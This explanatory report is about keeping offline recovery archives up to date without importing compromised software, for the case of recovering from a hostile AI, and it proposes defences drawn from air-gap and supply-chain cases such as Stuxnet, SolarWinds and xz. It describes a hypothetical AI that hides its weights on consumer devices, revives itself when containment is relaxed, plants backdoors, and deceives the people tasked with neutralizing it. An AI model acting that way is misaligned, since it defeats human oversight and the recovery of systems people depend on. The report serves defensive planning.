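# Updating offline recovery archives without importing compromised content

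## What is an offline recovery archive, and why does it need updating?

An offline recovery archive is a store of software, hardware designs and instructions, kept off every network so that people could rebuild their computing after an attacker had compromised the machines in use. The attacker here is a hostile AI, an AI system that acts against human control and may still be running while people try to recover. Hardly anyone has written about archives for recovering from such an attack. The closest practice comes from ransomware recovery, the protection of power and water systems, and bank backups, where the attackers have so far been human.

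### What the archive would hold

The archive contains what people would need at each stage of a rebuild. They would first need a computer they can trust, so the archive includes spare machines that have never been online. Those machines need firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and runs its parts) and an operating system. To repair or change this software, people need its source code (the text programmers write) and a compiler, which turns that text into instructions a processor can run. The spare machines will wear out, and making more requires chip and board designs. The archive also needs manuals, preferably on paper or film, because nobody will be able to look anything up online.

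Official guidance already covers part of this list. The *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tells organisations to keep backups offline because many variants of ransomware (malware that locks files for ransom) try to find and delete or encrypt any backups they can reach. It also recommends "golden images", which are ready-made copies of an operating system and its applications that staff can load onto a blank machine. Some images will not install properly on different hardware, so the guide suggests storing source code or executable programs with them and keeping spare hardware.

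The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025), which advises operators of critical infrastructure, comes closer still. It advises them to prepare to run vital systems cut off from all other networks for three months, and to rebuild those systems completely. For the rebuild, they should keep offline "known-good and tested" backups of firmware, configuration and processes, and store spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly. The guidance covers cases where the ordinary backups are missing or can't be trusted, or where nobody is confident that the intruder is gone. However, it concerns state hackers and criminals, and a single operator rebuilding its own plant can normally expect suppliers to keep making parts. People recovering from a hostile AI could not count on that, so their archive would also need the hardware designs.

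An item is "known-good" if somebody checked it and judged it free of tampering as of a stated date. Later evidence can overturn that judgement.

### Hashes, signatures, air gaps and backdoors

Suppose a waterworks wants to add the newest firmware for its pump controllers to its archive. The archive sits behind an air gap: no network connection joins it to the outside. An engineer therefore downloads the file on another machine and carries it in on a disc. (Air gaps can fail, as the Stuxnet malware showed when it damaged centrifuges in Iran.)

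Before accepting the file, the engineer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the firmware's hash matches the one in the manufacturer's printed documentation, the file on the disc is the file the manufacturer hashed. The engineer then checks the digital signature, which shows that the holder of a particular signing key approved the file. The manufacturer keeps this key secret, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

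Both checks pass, but they would also pass if someone inside the manufacturer's systems had added a backdoor, a hidden function that gives an attacker access or control, before the firmware was hashed and signed. The backdoor might, for example, make every controller accept a second, undocumented password. The hash would still match because the file has not changed since it was hashed, and the signature would still be valid because the manufacturer did approve the file. Hashes and signatures can show that a file is the one a particular party approved, but not that the file was sound at the time, which is much harder to establish.

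### The situation the archive is for

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest account of what recovery from a hostile AI might involve. Its framework covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Only the extremely costly incidents leave a recovery to plan for. Gruetzemacher divides these into accidental incidents, such as fast-moving AI agents setting off an unintended cascade, and adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

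The response begins with containment, in which authorities cut off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power that the AI needs to operate. A mild incident might only require isolating a single data centre. The most extreme measures shut down power and production, and would probably harm billions of people through the loss of medical, food and water supplies. The AI need not be destroyed at this stage, as long as it can no longer act freely.

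The next step, threat neutralization, is to eliminate the AI before anyone relaxes containment. Gruetzemacher argues that if people reconnect the networks too early, they return to roughly the conditions they started from. The last step, recovery, restores what the AI and the containment measures broke. It can start while a contained AI survives somewhere, but is then harder and less likely to succeed.

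The archive starts to matter at neutralization, because an adversarial AI could prepare for it. In Gruetzemacher's hypothetical example, an AI splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hides the pieces on many consumer devices. It also leaves behind a small program that monitors news and communications. When the program detects signs that containment is being relaxed, it reassembles the pieces and restarts the AI with a prompt written beforehand. Gruetzemacher concedes that such a system might need excessive computation and run very slowly. But malicious code in an archive could be much smaller than a whole model. A few lines in a compiler or a firmware file might be enough to let a surviving copy back in.

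Gruetzemacher estimates that replacing the network and computing equipment outright would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, although people would be unlikely to go that far unless the damage was nearly existential. The new equipment would still need software, and copying it from the old machines would undo much of the benefit of replacing them. The software therefore has to come from somewhere the AI could not reach.

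### The attacker

Planning for such an archive means assuming an attacker that can find software flaws nobody else knows about. This is the least speculative part of the threat model. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two UK government pilots using frontier AI helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in the government's own systems. An attacker with the same ability could use it against the archive's software, including the programs custodians use to inspect new files.

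The attacker may also have written some of the material offered for the archive. If people used the AI as a programming assistant before the incident, its code may already be inside ordinary, correctly signed products from reputable firms. The attacker can wait for years, because leaving a backdoor in place takes no effort and little is lost if nobody restores from the archive for a decade.

Finally, it can deceive the custodians. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI that is still running to use persuasion and deception on the people trying to neutralize it. Against an archive, this could be as mundane as a convincing security notice urging custodians to import a particular fix at once.

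It makes sense to assume a strong attacker because the archive is meant for use when ordinary backups have failed, and the people restoring from it will have nothing better to check it against. Many real incidents would involve a weaker attacker or none at all. In an accidental loss of control, for example, nobody is hiding anything, and ordinary backups might be enough.

Gruetzemacher, building on earlier work by researchers at the think tank RAND, argues for defences that rest on physical and mathematical constraints that even the most capable AI cannot get round. An AI cannot alter a disc in a locked room that no person or device ever enters. It needs a file, a piece of equipment or a person to reach the disc, and each update to the archive brings in at least one of these.

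### How far governments have prepared

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise in which players took the roles of senior US national security officials. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

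In all four runs, players judged that critical infrastructure was probably too badly compromised to recover easily, and they wanted backups to which it could be reset. One group added that the AI would probably have compromised telecommunications too, so responders would need a trusted way to communicate. Players also indicated that the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities needed for a plan to find and shut down compromised systems.

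This is evidence that participants felt a need for backups, but little more. There were about 50 participants, roughly a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, and the scenario left them no doubt that the AI had escaped control. The account of the backups is one short paragraph that omits what they would contain and who would keep them current.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), another RAND study, found gaps at an earlier stage. Governments had no common framework for analysing a loss of control and no clear thresholds for when one should trigger an emergency response. The study also warned that safeguards such as firewalls and malware detection, though essential, might not be enough to contain an AI that is out of control.

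Governments have acted since then, mostly on the early stages of a crisis. In July 2026 CISA (2026) and its Australian counterpart, with the FBI and other partners, published joint guidance on isolating vital systems during a serious incident. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's announcement, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, lists advanced AI among the developments making attackers more capable. In October the Cabinet Office said work was under way on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle.

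### Existing stores that come close

The best-known offline store of software is the Arctic Code Vault, which belongs to GitHub, a website where millions of programmers publish their code. It is 250 metres deep in the permafrost, in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, Norway. According to the project's page, *Arctic Code Vault*, it holds a snapshot, taken on 2 February 2020, of every active public repository (a project's folder of code). A repository counted as active if it had at least 250 stars, had changed since the previous November, or had changed in the past year and had a star from at least one user. GitHub's partner Piql wrote the resulting 21 terabytes onto 186 reels of photographic film (GitHub, 2020).

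GitHub built the vault to preserve open-source software for a thousand years, for historians as much as for engineers, and some of its choices would make a rebuild harder. It kept only the latest version of each project, without the history of changes that a reviewer might want to search for tampering. It left out compiled files larger than 100 kilobytes for all but the popular projects, so people restoring the rest would often need a working compiler first. GitHub selected projects by activity and popularity, and the film also preserves any backdoors the code contained when it was copied.

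The vault has received one notable addition, described in GitHub's post *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*. About two years after the first deposit, the company added a "Tech Tree" (a mostly human-readable collection on how computers and their underlying technologies work) and copies of Wikipedia and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The post gives a count of 188 reels, and the code on them was still the February 2020 snapshot.

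Sheltered Harbor, which the US financial industry launched in 2016, lets a bank store encrypted customer account records in a secure vault so that customers can still reach their money after a cyberattack, through another institution if the bank cannot recover in time (ABA Banking Journal, 2016). According to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*, the scheme is meant for a catastrophe in which a bank's critical systems fail along with their backups. Participating banks update the data every night and keep the vault separate from their other systems. According to FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor*, the scheme's specification passes to the Resilience Congress of FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing information on threats. The congress is made up of senior executives from FS-ISAC's member firms.

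In *Secure Tertiary Data Backup* (2021), Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, asked every bank to assess whether it needed a third backup, because destructive malware can corrupt both the live data and the usual copies. In a May 2026 circular, the HKMA told banks that already had a third backup to review whether it could serve them better in a destructive attack (HKMA, 2026).

Nightly updating suits account records better than it would suit software. A bank can check a doubtful balance against customers' statements and other banks' books, but there may be no independent record of what a new compiler ought to contain. Unlike account records, the compiler also runs on the machines people are trying to make safe.

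### The dilemma

An archive becomes less useful if custodians never update it. Code from February 2020 has no drivers for newer hardware, and it contains flaws that attackers have had years to study. But every addition gives an attacker a chance to plant a backdoor in the one store people would turn to after they had stopped trusting everything else.

Ransomware victims face a milder version of the same choice. A review of recovery in factories, *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), lists "backup over-trust" among the ways recovery fails, in which responders assume that the newest backup is clean, restore it, and bring the intruder back with it. The remedy is to choose a restore point mainly on evidence that it is clean and consistent, and to give less weight to how recent it is. That works best when investigators can date the break-in and restore from a point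 before it. But a hostile AI may have been contributing to ordinary software for years before anyone noticed, so custodians deciding whether to accept this year's compiler would not know whether the tampering had already begun.

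## How have attackers got into machines that were never online?

In almost every publicly known case, somebody carried the malware in on a USB drive, usually without knowing it, while doing something ordinary such as moving a document. Custodians who update an offline recovery archive do the same kind of work and could make the same mistake. The known cases involved espionage or industrial sabotage, however, so applying them to archives is an extrapolation.

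### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, was analysed by the security company Symantec in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). It targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run motors, valves and pumps. Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers running Siemens's Step 7 software, and many of those computers have no network connection.

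By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60% of them in Iran. It could count only machines that could contact the attackers' servers, so the total leaves out the isolated computers Stuxnet was built to reach. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these logs to trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

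In the fastest case, the code first infected a target organisation 12 hours after the attackers compiled it. The median was 26 days, though Symantec warns that wrongly set clocks could have distorted these figures. The first machine infected was not necessarily an isolated one. Still, custodians who announce next month's imports may be giving a capable attacker enough time to prepare.

Nobody outside the operation knows how Stuxnet first got in. In a scenario that Symantec labels "only speculation", the attackers first obtain the plant's design documents and build a replica to test their code on. A contractor or insider then introduces the malware, knowingly or not, perhaps on a removable drive. Symantec also guesses that the work took five to ten core developers about six months. Stuxnet's behavior once inside is much more certain, because Symantec could read the code.

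**Removable drives.** Stuxnet copied itself onto removable drives that people plugged into infected computers. Symantec thinks it spread through office networks first, then reached the engineers' isolated machines on these drives. The 2010 versions exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts that let the malware run as soon as someone opened the drive's folder, even if they didn't open any files. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2010, more than a year after the earliest known Stuxnet attacks, which had used a different method.

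Stuxnet also hid its files on the drive and deleted them once the drive had infected three computers, so an investigator who examined the drive later might find nothing. Plugging in a drive just to look at its contents can be enough to compromise an archive's machine, and finding the drive clean afterwards is only weak evidence that it was never infected.

**Project files.** Stuxnet also infected Step 7 projects, the folders in which engineers keep the programs and settings for a plant's controllers. When an engineer opened an infected project, the Siemens software loaded and ran the malware inside it. Packing the project into a zip file did not prevent this.

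The engineers would have thought of a project file as data, but it could carry code. A recovery archive would contain many similar files, because chip layouts, board designs and controller settings all come as projects for complicated design software. If custodians checked programs strictly but let "data" in with little checking, they would leave open one of the routes that Stuxnet used.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an older version that was circulating by November 2007 and spread only through Step 7 projects, which people passed on by removable drive or could have sent by email. This version exploited a weakness in the Siemens software but none in Microsoft's, so keeping Windows fully patched would not have stopped it.

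Somebody submitted a copy of this version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007. Symantec recognised it only after publishing its work on the later versions in 2010. A file that passes a scan today may contain malware that nobody can recognise yet, which is a good reason to keep a copy of every import and scan it again in later years.

The attackers signed Stuxnet's drivers (the software that lets an operating system control a device) with certificates from two companies, Realtek Semiconductor and JMicron Technology. A certificate shows that a signing key belongs to a particular company. Symantec speculates that someone may have physically entered both companies' offices, which are close together, and stolen what was needed to sign the drivers.

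The attackers signed a driver with Realtek's certificate on 25 January 2010, and the certificate authority Verisign revoked the certificate on 16 July. For almost six months, anyone checking the signature would have found it valid. Researchers found another driver on 17 July. It was signed with JMicron's certificate, which Verisign revoked on 22 July.

An archive machine with no network connection receives no updates about revoked certificates, so it would go on accepting the Realtek signature until someone brought in a current revocation list. Custodians therefore need to import these lists and recheck everything they have already accepted against them.

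**A self-contained payload.** Stuxnet could receive commands from two servers on the internet, but its makers could not expect the engineers' computers to reach them. So they put everything needed for the sabotage in the malware, including the conditions for starting it. Stuxnet checked for a controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) from either of two manufacturers. By Symantec's calculation, it then monitored the converters for nearly 13 days before interfering with them.

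An air gap would not disable a backdoor built like this. Testing might not reveal it either, since the sabotage would never have triggered on a test bench with 20 converters or during a one-week trial on the right equipment.

Infected computers on the same local network compared their versions of the malware, and any machine with an older copy fetched the newer one. The attackers therefore had to get only one new copy into the building to update the rest. Stuxnet 0.5 did something similar, and infected project files could also carry updates.

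In an archive that grows over many years, a small, dormant piece of malware accepted in one import could, in principle, get its missing parts from a later one. Custodians can make that harder by storing each batch of additions separately and never networking the archive's machines with each other.

**False inspection results.** Step 7 communicates with controllers through a library, a file of ready-made functions that other programs call. Stuxnet renamed the original library and put its own in its place. Of the 109 functions, the replacement passed calls to 93 on to the original unchanged, so Step 7 kept working normally. It intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read, write and list the code on a controller.

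An infected computer would therefore have hidden the tampering from an engineer who suspected a problem and called up the controller's program. According to Symantec, the tampering is easy to recognise from a clean computer, because two blocks of the controller's code begin with telltale instructions.

Antivirus software on the same machine was not a reliable check. Stuxnet looked for installed security products and, if it found certain ones, ran its own code inside the antivirus program. The plant's instrument readings could also be false. Stuxnet 0.5 was designed to record normal readings and play them back while it closed valves on the centrifuges, though McDonald and colleagues could not establish whether that attack succeeded.

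### Agent.btz and the cost of cleaning up

Stuxnet took unusual skill, but a much cruder worm, Agent.btz, got into classified US military networks in 2008. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote two years later that it arrived on an infected flash drive that somebody plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. According to a report carried by CHDS, a US centre for homeland security studies, Lynn said that the person was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one, and that the Pentagon had until then believed nobody could break into those classified systems. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), written for the Pentagon's press service, reports that Lynn called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

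Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. For *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, Shachtman (2010) spoke to members of the military who had worked on the clean-up and were much less sure. Agent.btz was a variant of a worm that Symantec had rated "very low" risk. It is also unclear whether any data got out, because the classified networks had only very limited connections to the internet.

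Who was responsible makes little difference to an archive. Even if Lynn was right that spies were behind the infection, they got in with a mediocre tool, and the doubters think it was a common worm that nobody had aimed at the network. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, and the Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The work was hard partly because the military did not know what computers it had. General Kevin Chilton, who ran US Strategic Command, asked how many were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later. An archive is far smaller, so its custodians could list every machine and disc and record what each has been connected to.

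### GoldenJackal and the returning drive

Agent.btz needed only one careless transfer, while the espionage group GoldenJackal exploited people who carried the same drive back and forth. The security company ESET traced the group's tools to attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024.

In ESET's reconstruction, the embassy attack began on a computer with internet access, where malware copied itself to any USB drive that was plugged in. ESET did not recover the component that did the copying. Judging by a similar tool from the same group, it probably posed as a folder on the drive so that someone at the isolated computer would click on it. The malware then saved details of that computer to the drive. When someone plugged the drive back into the connected computer, the malware sent those details to the attackers,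 who could send back programs. The next time the drive was plugged into the isolated computer, those programs ran automatically.

The staff were in effect a slow network connection, carrying data one way or the other on each trip. ESET never learned how GoldenJackal got into the first computer, and it had to infer some of the steps, but the weakness was clearly that the same drive kept returning. If a disc goes into the archive and never comes out, the attackers get no report on what they have reached and cannot tailor the next delivery to it.

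### Ways around a checkpoint

Some attackers have planned for defenders who check every drive on a separate machine first. Trend Micro, another security company, followed a group it calls Tropic Trooper, which had used malware named USBferry since 2014 to steal military documents. The group knew that well-defended organisations might check USB drives this way, so it looked for related organisations with weaker security. In one case it moved from a military hospital into the military's isolated network. For an archive, the equivalent of the hospital might be a university that supplies its compilers, or a contractor who services its disc drives.

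Malware can also be hidden in software that people have a good reason to import. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* reproduces a report that some versions of Ramsay attached copies of themselves to every program file they found on removable drives and shared folders. Users probably then carried the infected programs into isolated networks. A hash check can catch this, but only if the custodians have the correct hash from somewhere the malware could not reach and compute the imported file's hash on a clean machine.

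Checks can also fail because nobody carries them out. *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (Newsweek, 2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei, which had obtained internal documents of Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force. According to Nikkei, six of eight USB drives that the army received during earthquake relief in March 2024 carried malware. People had connected them to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. The army noticed only in February 2025, when a soldier reported that a computer was running slowly.

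The army's own findings, published on 15 September 2026, differ in some respects. According to 三村 (2026), in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* on a Japanese security news site, the army said that one of its members had brought in the infected drive against its rules. The regional headquarters still registered it as official equipment during the earthquake response. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems cut off from the internet, and skipped the virus check that the rules required for each use. The defence ministry described the malware as an old-fashioned type that only copied itself, and found no sign that it had spread to connected systems or leaked anything. Neither the army nor the ministry has confirmed Nikkei's report of a link to China, and investigators could not establish where the drive came from.

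Even by the official account, an unknown drive was in use on isolated systems for about ten months, although the army already had a ban and a compulsory scan. Registration made things worse because it gave a drive of unknown origin the status of approved equipment. It also happened in an emergency, when people are most tempted to make exceptions, and recovery from a hostile AI would put custodians under far more pressure than earthquake relief did. The army now plans to record where each drive came from and to enforce the scan at every use. The government also announced an audit of USB use across local governments (Seo, 2026, *Japan to Launch Nationwide Audit After Malware-Infested USB Breach in China-Linked Case*).

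### How typical are these cases?

The best overview is ESET (2021), which compares all 17 publicly known malware frameworks (sets of tools that work together) for attacking air-gapped networks. All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to cross the gap. More than 75% used malicious shortcut or autorun files on the drives, either to get into the first isolated machine or to spread from there. Autorun is a Windows feature that starts a program when someone inserts a drive. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical shortcut flaws in the preceding decade, so fixing one did not stop shortcut attacks for long.

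About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so their operators could not update the malware or send it new commands once it was inside. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands.

ESET found no verified case of attackers using exotic physical channels, in which malware signals to a nearby receiver through something like faint radio emissions. Researchers regularly demonstrate new channels of this kind. In October, *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on one that uses USB power controls and changes in phone charging. But SPECTER leaks data from a computer that an attacker has already compromised. Most of what a recovery archive holds is not secret, so compromised content coming in is a greater threat than data leaking out. ESET also advises defenders to deal with methods seen in real attacks before theoretical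 ones.

The sample is seriously biased, though. Security companies find much of their malware through reports their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers send no reports. The known cases therefore probably lean towards attacks that also touched a connected machine, or that were clumsy enough for someone to notice. Even then, detection can take years. SecurityWeek, covering the study, noted that one framework, USBStealer, dates back to 2005 and that nobody described it publicly until 2014. Three of the 17 frameworks are known only from leaked documents, and ESET has never found a working copy of them.

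ESET's definition narrows the sample further. To count, malware had to have a hidden way of passing information between the isolated system and the attacker. Malware that went in, did damage and never reported back would not qualify, however successful it was. That is the kind an archive has most reason to fear, since a backdoor waiting in a stored compiler has no need to send anything out. The finding that all 17 frameworks were built for espionage partly reflects this choice. (ESET includes Stuxnet because it also collected information about Step 7 projects.)

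So the comparison is good evidence that USB drives are dangerous, but weak evidence that other routes are safe. An archive running on something other than Windows would have avoided all 17 frameworks, but a hostile AI could write malware for whatever system the custodians chose. USB drives also still spread malware. In November 2026, Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* described new infections from a USB worm whose servers the police had seized in 2019.

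### Rules for bringing files in

An archive should first ban general-purpose USB drives, which people reuse for different jobs on different machines. Write-once discs are a better choice if each one enters the archive once and stays there. A data diode, whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, also prevents return traffic. Neither makes the incoming files safe. The Japanese case suggests that a written ban is not enough, so the archive would be wise to remove or block the USB ports on its machines and allow no emergency exceptions.

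Custodians should also never open an imported file on an archive machine. Given how Stuxnet spread, "opening" includes listing a folder, previewing a document and unpacking a zip file. Custodians should do that work on an import station, a separate set of machines for receiving and examining new material. The archive's own machines may not need to read the new disc at all, because custodians can label it, record the hash computed at the import station, and shelve it. This only postpones the risk, since somebody will have to open the files during a recovery. But in the meantime investigators may learn to recognise malware that nobody could identify when it arrived, as happened with Stuxnet 0.5.

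Finally, custodians should inspect an import from a machine that it has never touched. If they install a new program on a test computer and use that same computer to check what changed, the program could hide its changes from them, as happened to the engineer whose Step 7 library had been replaced. They should instead shut down the test computer, take out its disk and examine the disk from a second computer that has never run the program or anything else from the same delivery. The second computer should read the disk as raw data, without opening the files on it, and custodians should rebuild that computer from known-good copies before the next import.

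Even then, the second computer can only show what the program did during the test. It also helps less if its software came from the same supplier as the import, because an attacker inside that supplier could have tampered with both. And if the supplier's genuine update contained the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare it with.

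## How has tampering arrived inside genuine software updates?

Attackers have tampered with programs before the supplier signed them, and they have signed malware in a supplier's name. Both methods give the customer a file with a valid signature, so the signature does not prove that the file is safe. Stuxnet's makers used stolen certificates, but the attackers behind SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Flame did not need to steal a key. They got in at different points, so a check that would have detected one attack could easily have missed another.

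### SolarWinds: a swap during the build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Much of the US federal government used it, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The Hacker News (2021) reported that intruders first entered the company's network on 4 September 2019. In October, SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers an update containing harmless code that the intruders had inserted as a test. By February 2020 the intruders were inserting a real backdoor, later named Sunburst, which became public in December 2020.

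*SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, one of the firms that investigated, explains how the backdoor got in. The intruders had left a small program on a server where SolarWinds compiled Orion. The program checked every second whether an Orion build was running. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish, and put the original back. SolarWinds then signed and shipped the compromised build.

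A reviewer who read Orion's stored source code would have found nothing wrong. The intruders also tried to avoid build errors that might alert a developer. Their program checked the hash of the original file before replacing it, probably to make sure the backdoored version would still be compatible, and the added code disabled compiler warnings about itself.

SecurityWeek reported that customers who installed the affected updates got the backdoor, but that the attackers seem to have been interested enough in only a few hundred to send them further malware. They would probably not have sent any to a trial installation at an archive, and custodians would have seen Orion working normally. According to SC Media, SolarWinds acknowledged that two customers had contacted its support staff about what, in hindsight, looked like early signs of the attack.

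The check most likely to have detected the tampering was to compile the same source on a separate, clean machine and compare the result with the program SolarWinds shipped. That requires a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always give an identical program, and access to the source, which SolarWinds did not publish. Custodians who want closed software in the archive would have to persuade the supplier to make the comparison or rely on the signature.

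### XZ Utils: a hostile maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. Volunteers called maintainers approve changes and publish new versions. According to TechTarget, one maintainer compromised the project over two years, so the attacker already had access that an outsider would have had to steal.

Freund (2024) disclosed the xz backdoor on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a message to a security mailing list. The backdoor affected versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Most of the hostile code sat in the public repository, disguised as sample files for testing the compression, but the line in the build instructions that activated it appeared only in the release packages, which maintainers prepare for others to compile. Compiling from a release package could run that line, which unpacked the hidden code and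 put it into the finished library. Libraries compiled straight from the repository did not contain the backdoor.

The trigger worked only on one type of Linux system, and only when the build appeared to be packaging software for a major Linux distribution. Freund thought the second condition was probably meant to hamper investigators. Once installed, the backdoor interfered with login key checks in the SSH server, the program administrators use to log in remotely. It stayed inactive when someone started the server from an ordinary terminal or under some debugging tools.

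Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He measured a refused login at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Few distributions had adopted the two versions by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions, so relatively few people were exposed. If the backdoor had used less processing power, it might have reached the stable editions.

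Comparing the release package with the repository would have exposed the extra line. This takes work because release packages usually contain generated files that the repository lacks, and a reviewer has to account for each one. Custodians could instead build from the repository's source, which in this case would have avoided the trigger but still imported the disguised files. A maintainer who can write to the repository could also put the trigger there, though someone would be more likely to see it.

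Rolling back to an older version might not have been safe either. Liguori (2024) pointed out on the same mailing list that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and could easily have altered older release packages. Someone downloading an old version that day could not tell from its signature whether it was the same file people had received years before. An archived copy from the original release could have shown whether the file had changed, which is a reason to take dated copies regularly even if nobody plans to use most of them.

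### Flame: a forged certificate

Flame was spying malware that could pass itself off as a Windows update. Its makers exploited a weakness in a hash function and never got into Microsoft's build process.

Microsoft ran a licensing service that issued certificates to business customers. Those certificates led back to Microsoft's own authority, but they contained a field that made Windows Vista and later versions reject them for signing programs. According to Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012), the attackers got rid of the field in roughly these steps:

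1. They requested certificates from the service until they could predict the serial number and dates it would put on the next one.
2. They prepared two certificates with the same hash under MD5, an old method. One was the certificate the service would issue. The other was a forgery without the troublesome field.
3. The service signed the first certificate. Because a signature covers the hash, Microsoft's signature was equally valid on the forgery.

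Two different files with the same hash are called a collision. In 2004, researchers had shown how to produce MD5 collisions, and from January 2009 Microsoft had barred the outside authorities it recognised from signing with MD5, but it overlooked its own licensing service. The cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed the forgery for CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, and found that the attackers had used a previously unknown variant of his published method. He judged that designing it had taken "world-class cryptanalysis".

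The attackers apparently forged the certificate in February 2010. Kaspersky Lab, a Hungarian university laboratory and Iran's computer emergency team announced the discovery of Flame on 28 May 2012, so the forgery went unnoticed for more than two years. Microsoft's engineers spotted it only when they examined the malware and saw that the certificate lacked the usual fields. Microsoft (2012) said that the attacks were highly targeted and that the vast majority of its customers were not at risk.

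Microsoft (2012) explained in a follow-up that the attackers also had to intercept the victim's internet traffic to deliver a false update. Custodians could have detected one by downloading the same update over two unrelated networks and comparing the copies. If an attacker controlled only one of the connections, the false copy would not have matched the genuine one.

Refusing MD5 signatures would also have worked, but only for custodians who knew MD5 was broken. An archive may have to rely on its records for decades, and a hostile AI might secretly break a hash method. It would be sensible to hash each file with two unrelated methods when it arrives, and to keep the list of hashes on paper.

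### Package repositories in 2025 and 2026

Most programs reuse packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that often depend on other packages. npm is the main public collection of packages for JavaScript. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package there reaches everyone who installs that version.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the turning point to September 2025, when a worm called Shai-Hulud began stealing programmers' publishing credentials and using them to insert itself into more packages. UNU's *The Largest npm Supply Chain Attack* traces a separate attack that month to phishing. In March 2026, a North Korean group deceived the lead maintainer of Axios, a package that fetches data from websites, according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. The biggest attack came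 in August, and Likhith (2026) reconstructed it almost minute by minute in *ChainDrop npm Worm*.

| Date | Scale | Way in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 18 packages with over 2 billion weekly downloads | Phishing | UNU |
| March 2026 | 2 versions of Axios, live for about three hours | Deception of the lead maintainer | Techzine |
| 11 May 2026 | 84 versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes; 373 versions of 169 packages by the end of the day | Flaws in an automated release process | Unit 42 |
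| 19 May 2026 | 639 versions of 323 packages in about an hour | One maintainer's npm account | Unit 42 |
| 1 June 2026 | At least 32 Red Hat packages | An employee's GitHub account | Unit 42 |
| 4 August 2026 | 2,212 versions of 444 packages in under four hours (ChainDrop) | One maintainer's GitHub account | Likhith |

The counts are rough. For ChainDrop, CSA Singapore reported just over 1,300 versions two days later in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026). Estimates of Axios's weekly downloads range from 101 million in Willison's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) to more than 300 million in Techzine. Download figures also measure how popular a package normally is, not how many people installed the bad version in the few hours before npm removed it.

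For an archive, the most important development is that malicious packages have carried genuine provenance attestations. An attestation is a signed record of which source code and which automated process produced a package, so it shows more than an ordinary signature. The malicious Axios versions had none, which exposed the tampering. In ChainDrop, however, the attacker used the maintainer's account to add malware to the public source code, then let the project's normal release process publish it, so the first 11 packages had genuine attestations. As Likhith points out, provenance can prove which version of the source went into a package, but not that anyone authorised that version.

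The TanStack attackers got valid provenance without stealing a password first. They submitted a change to the project as outsiders, and the project's automated tests ran their code before anyone had approved it. The code left tampered files in a shared store, and the project's release process picked them up eight hours later. TanStack's postmortem, summarised in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), confirms that 84 compromised versions were published in six minutes.

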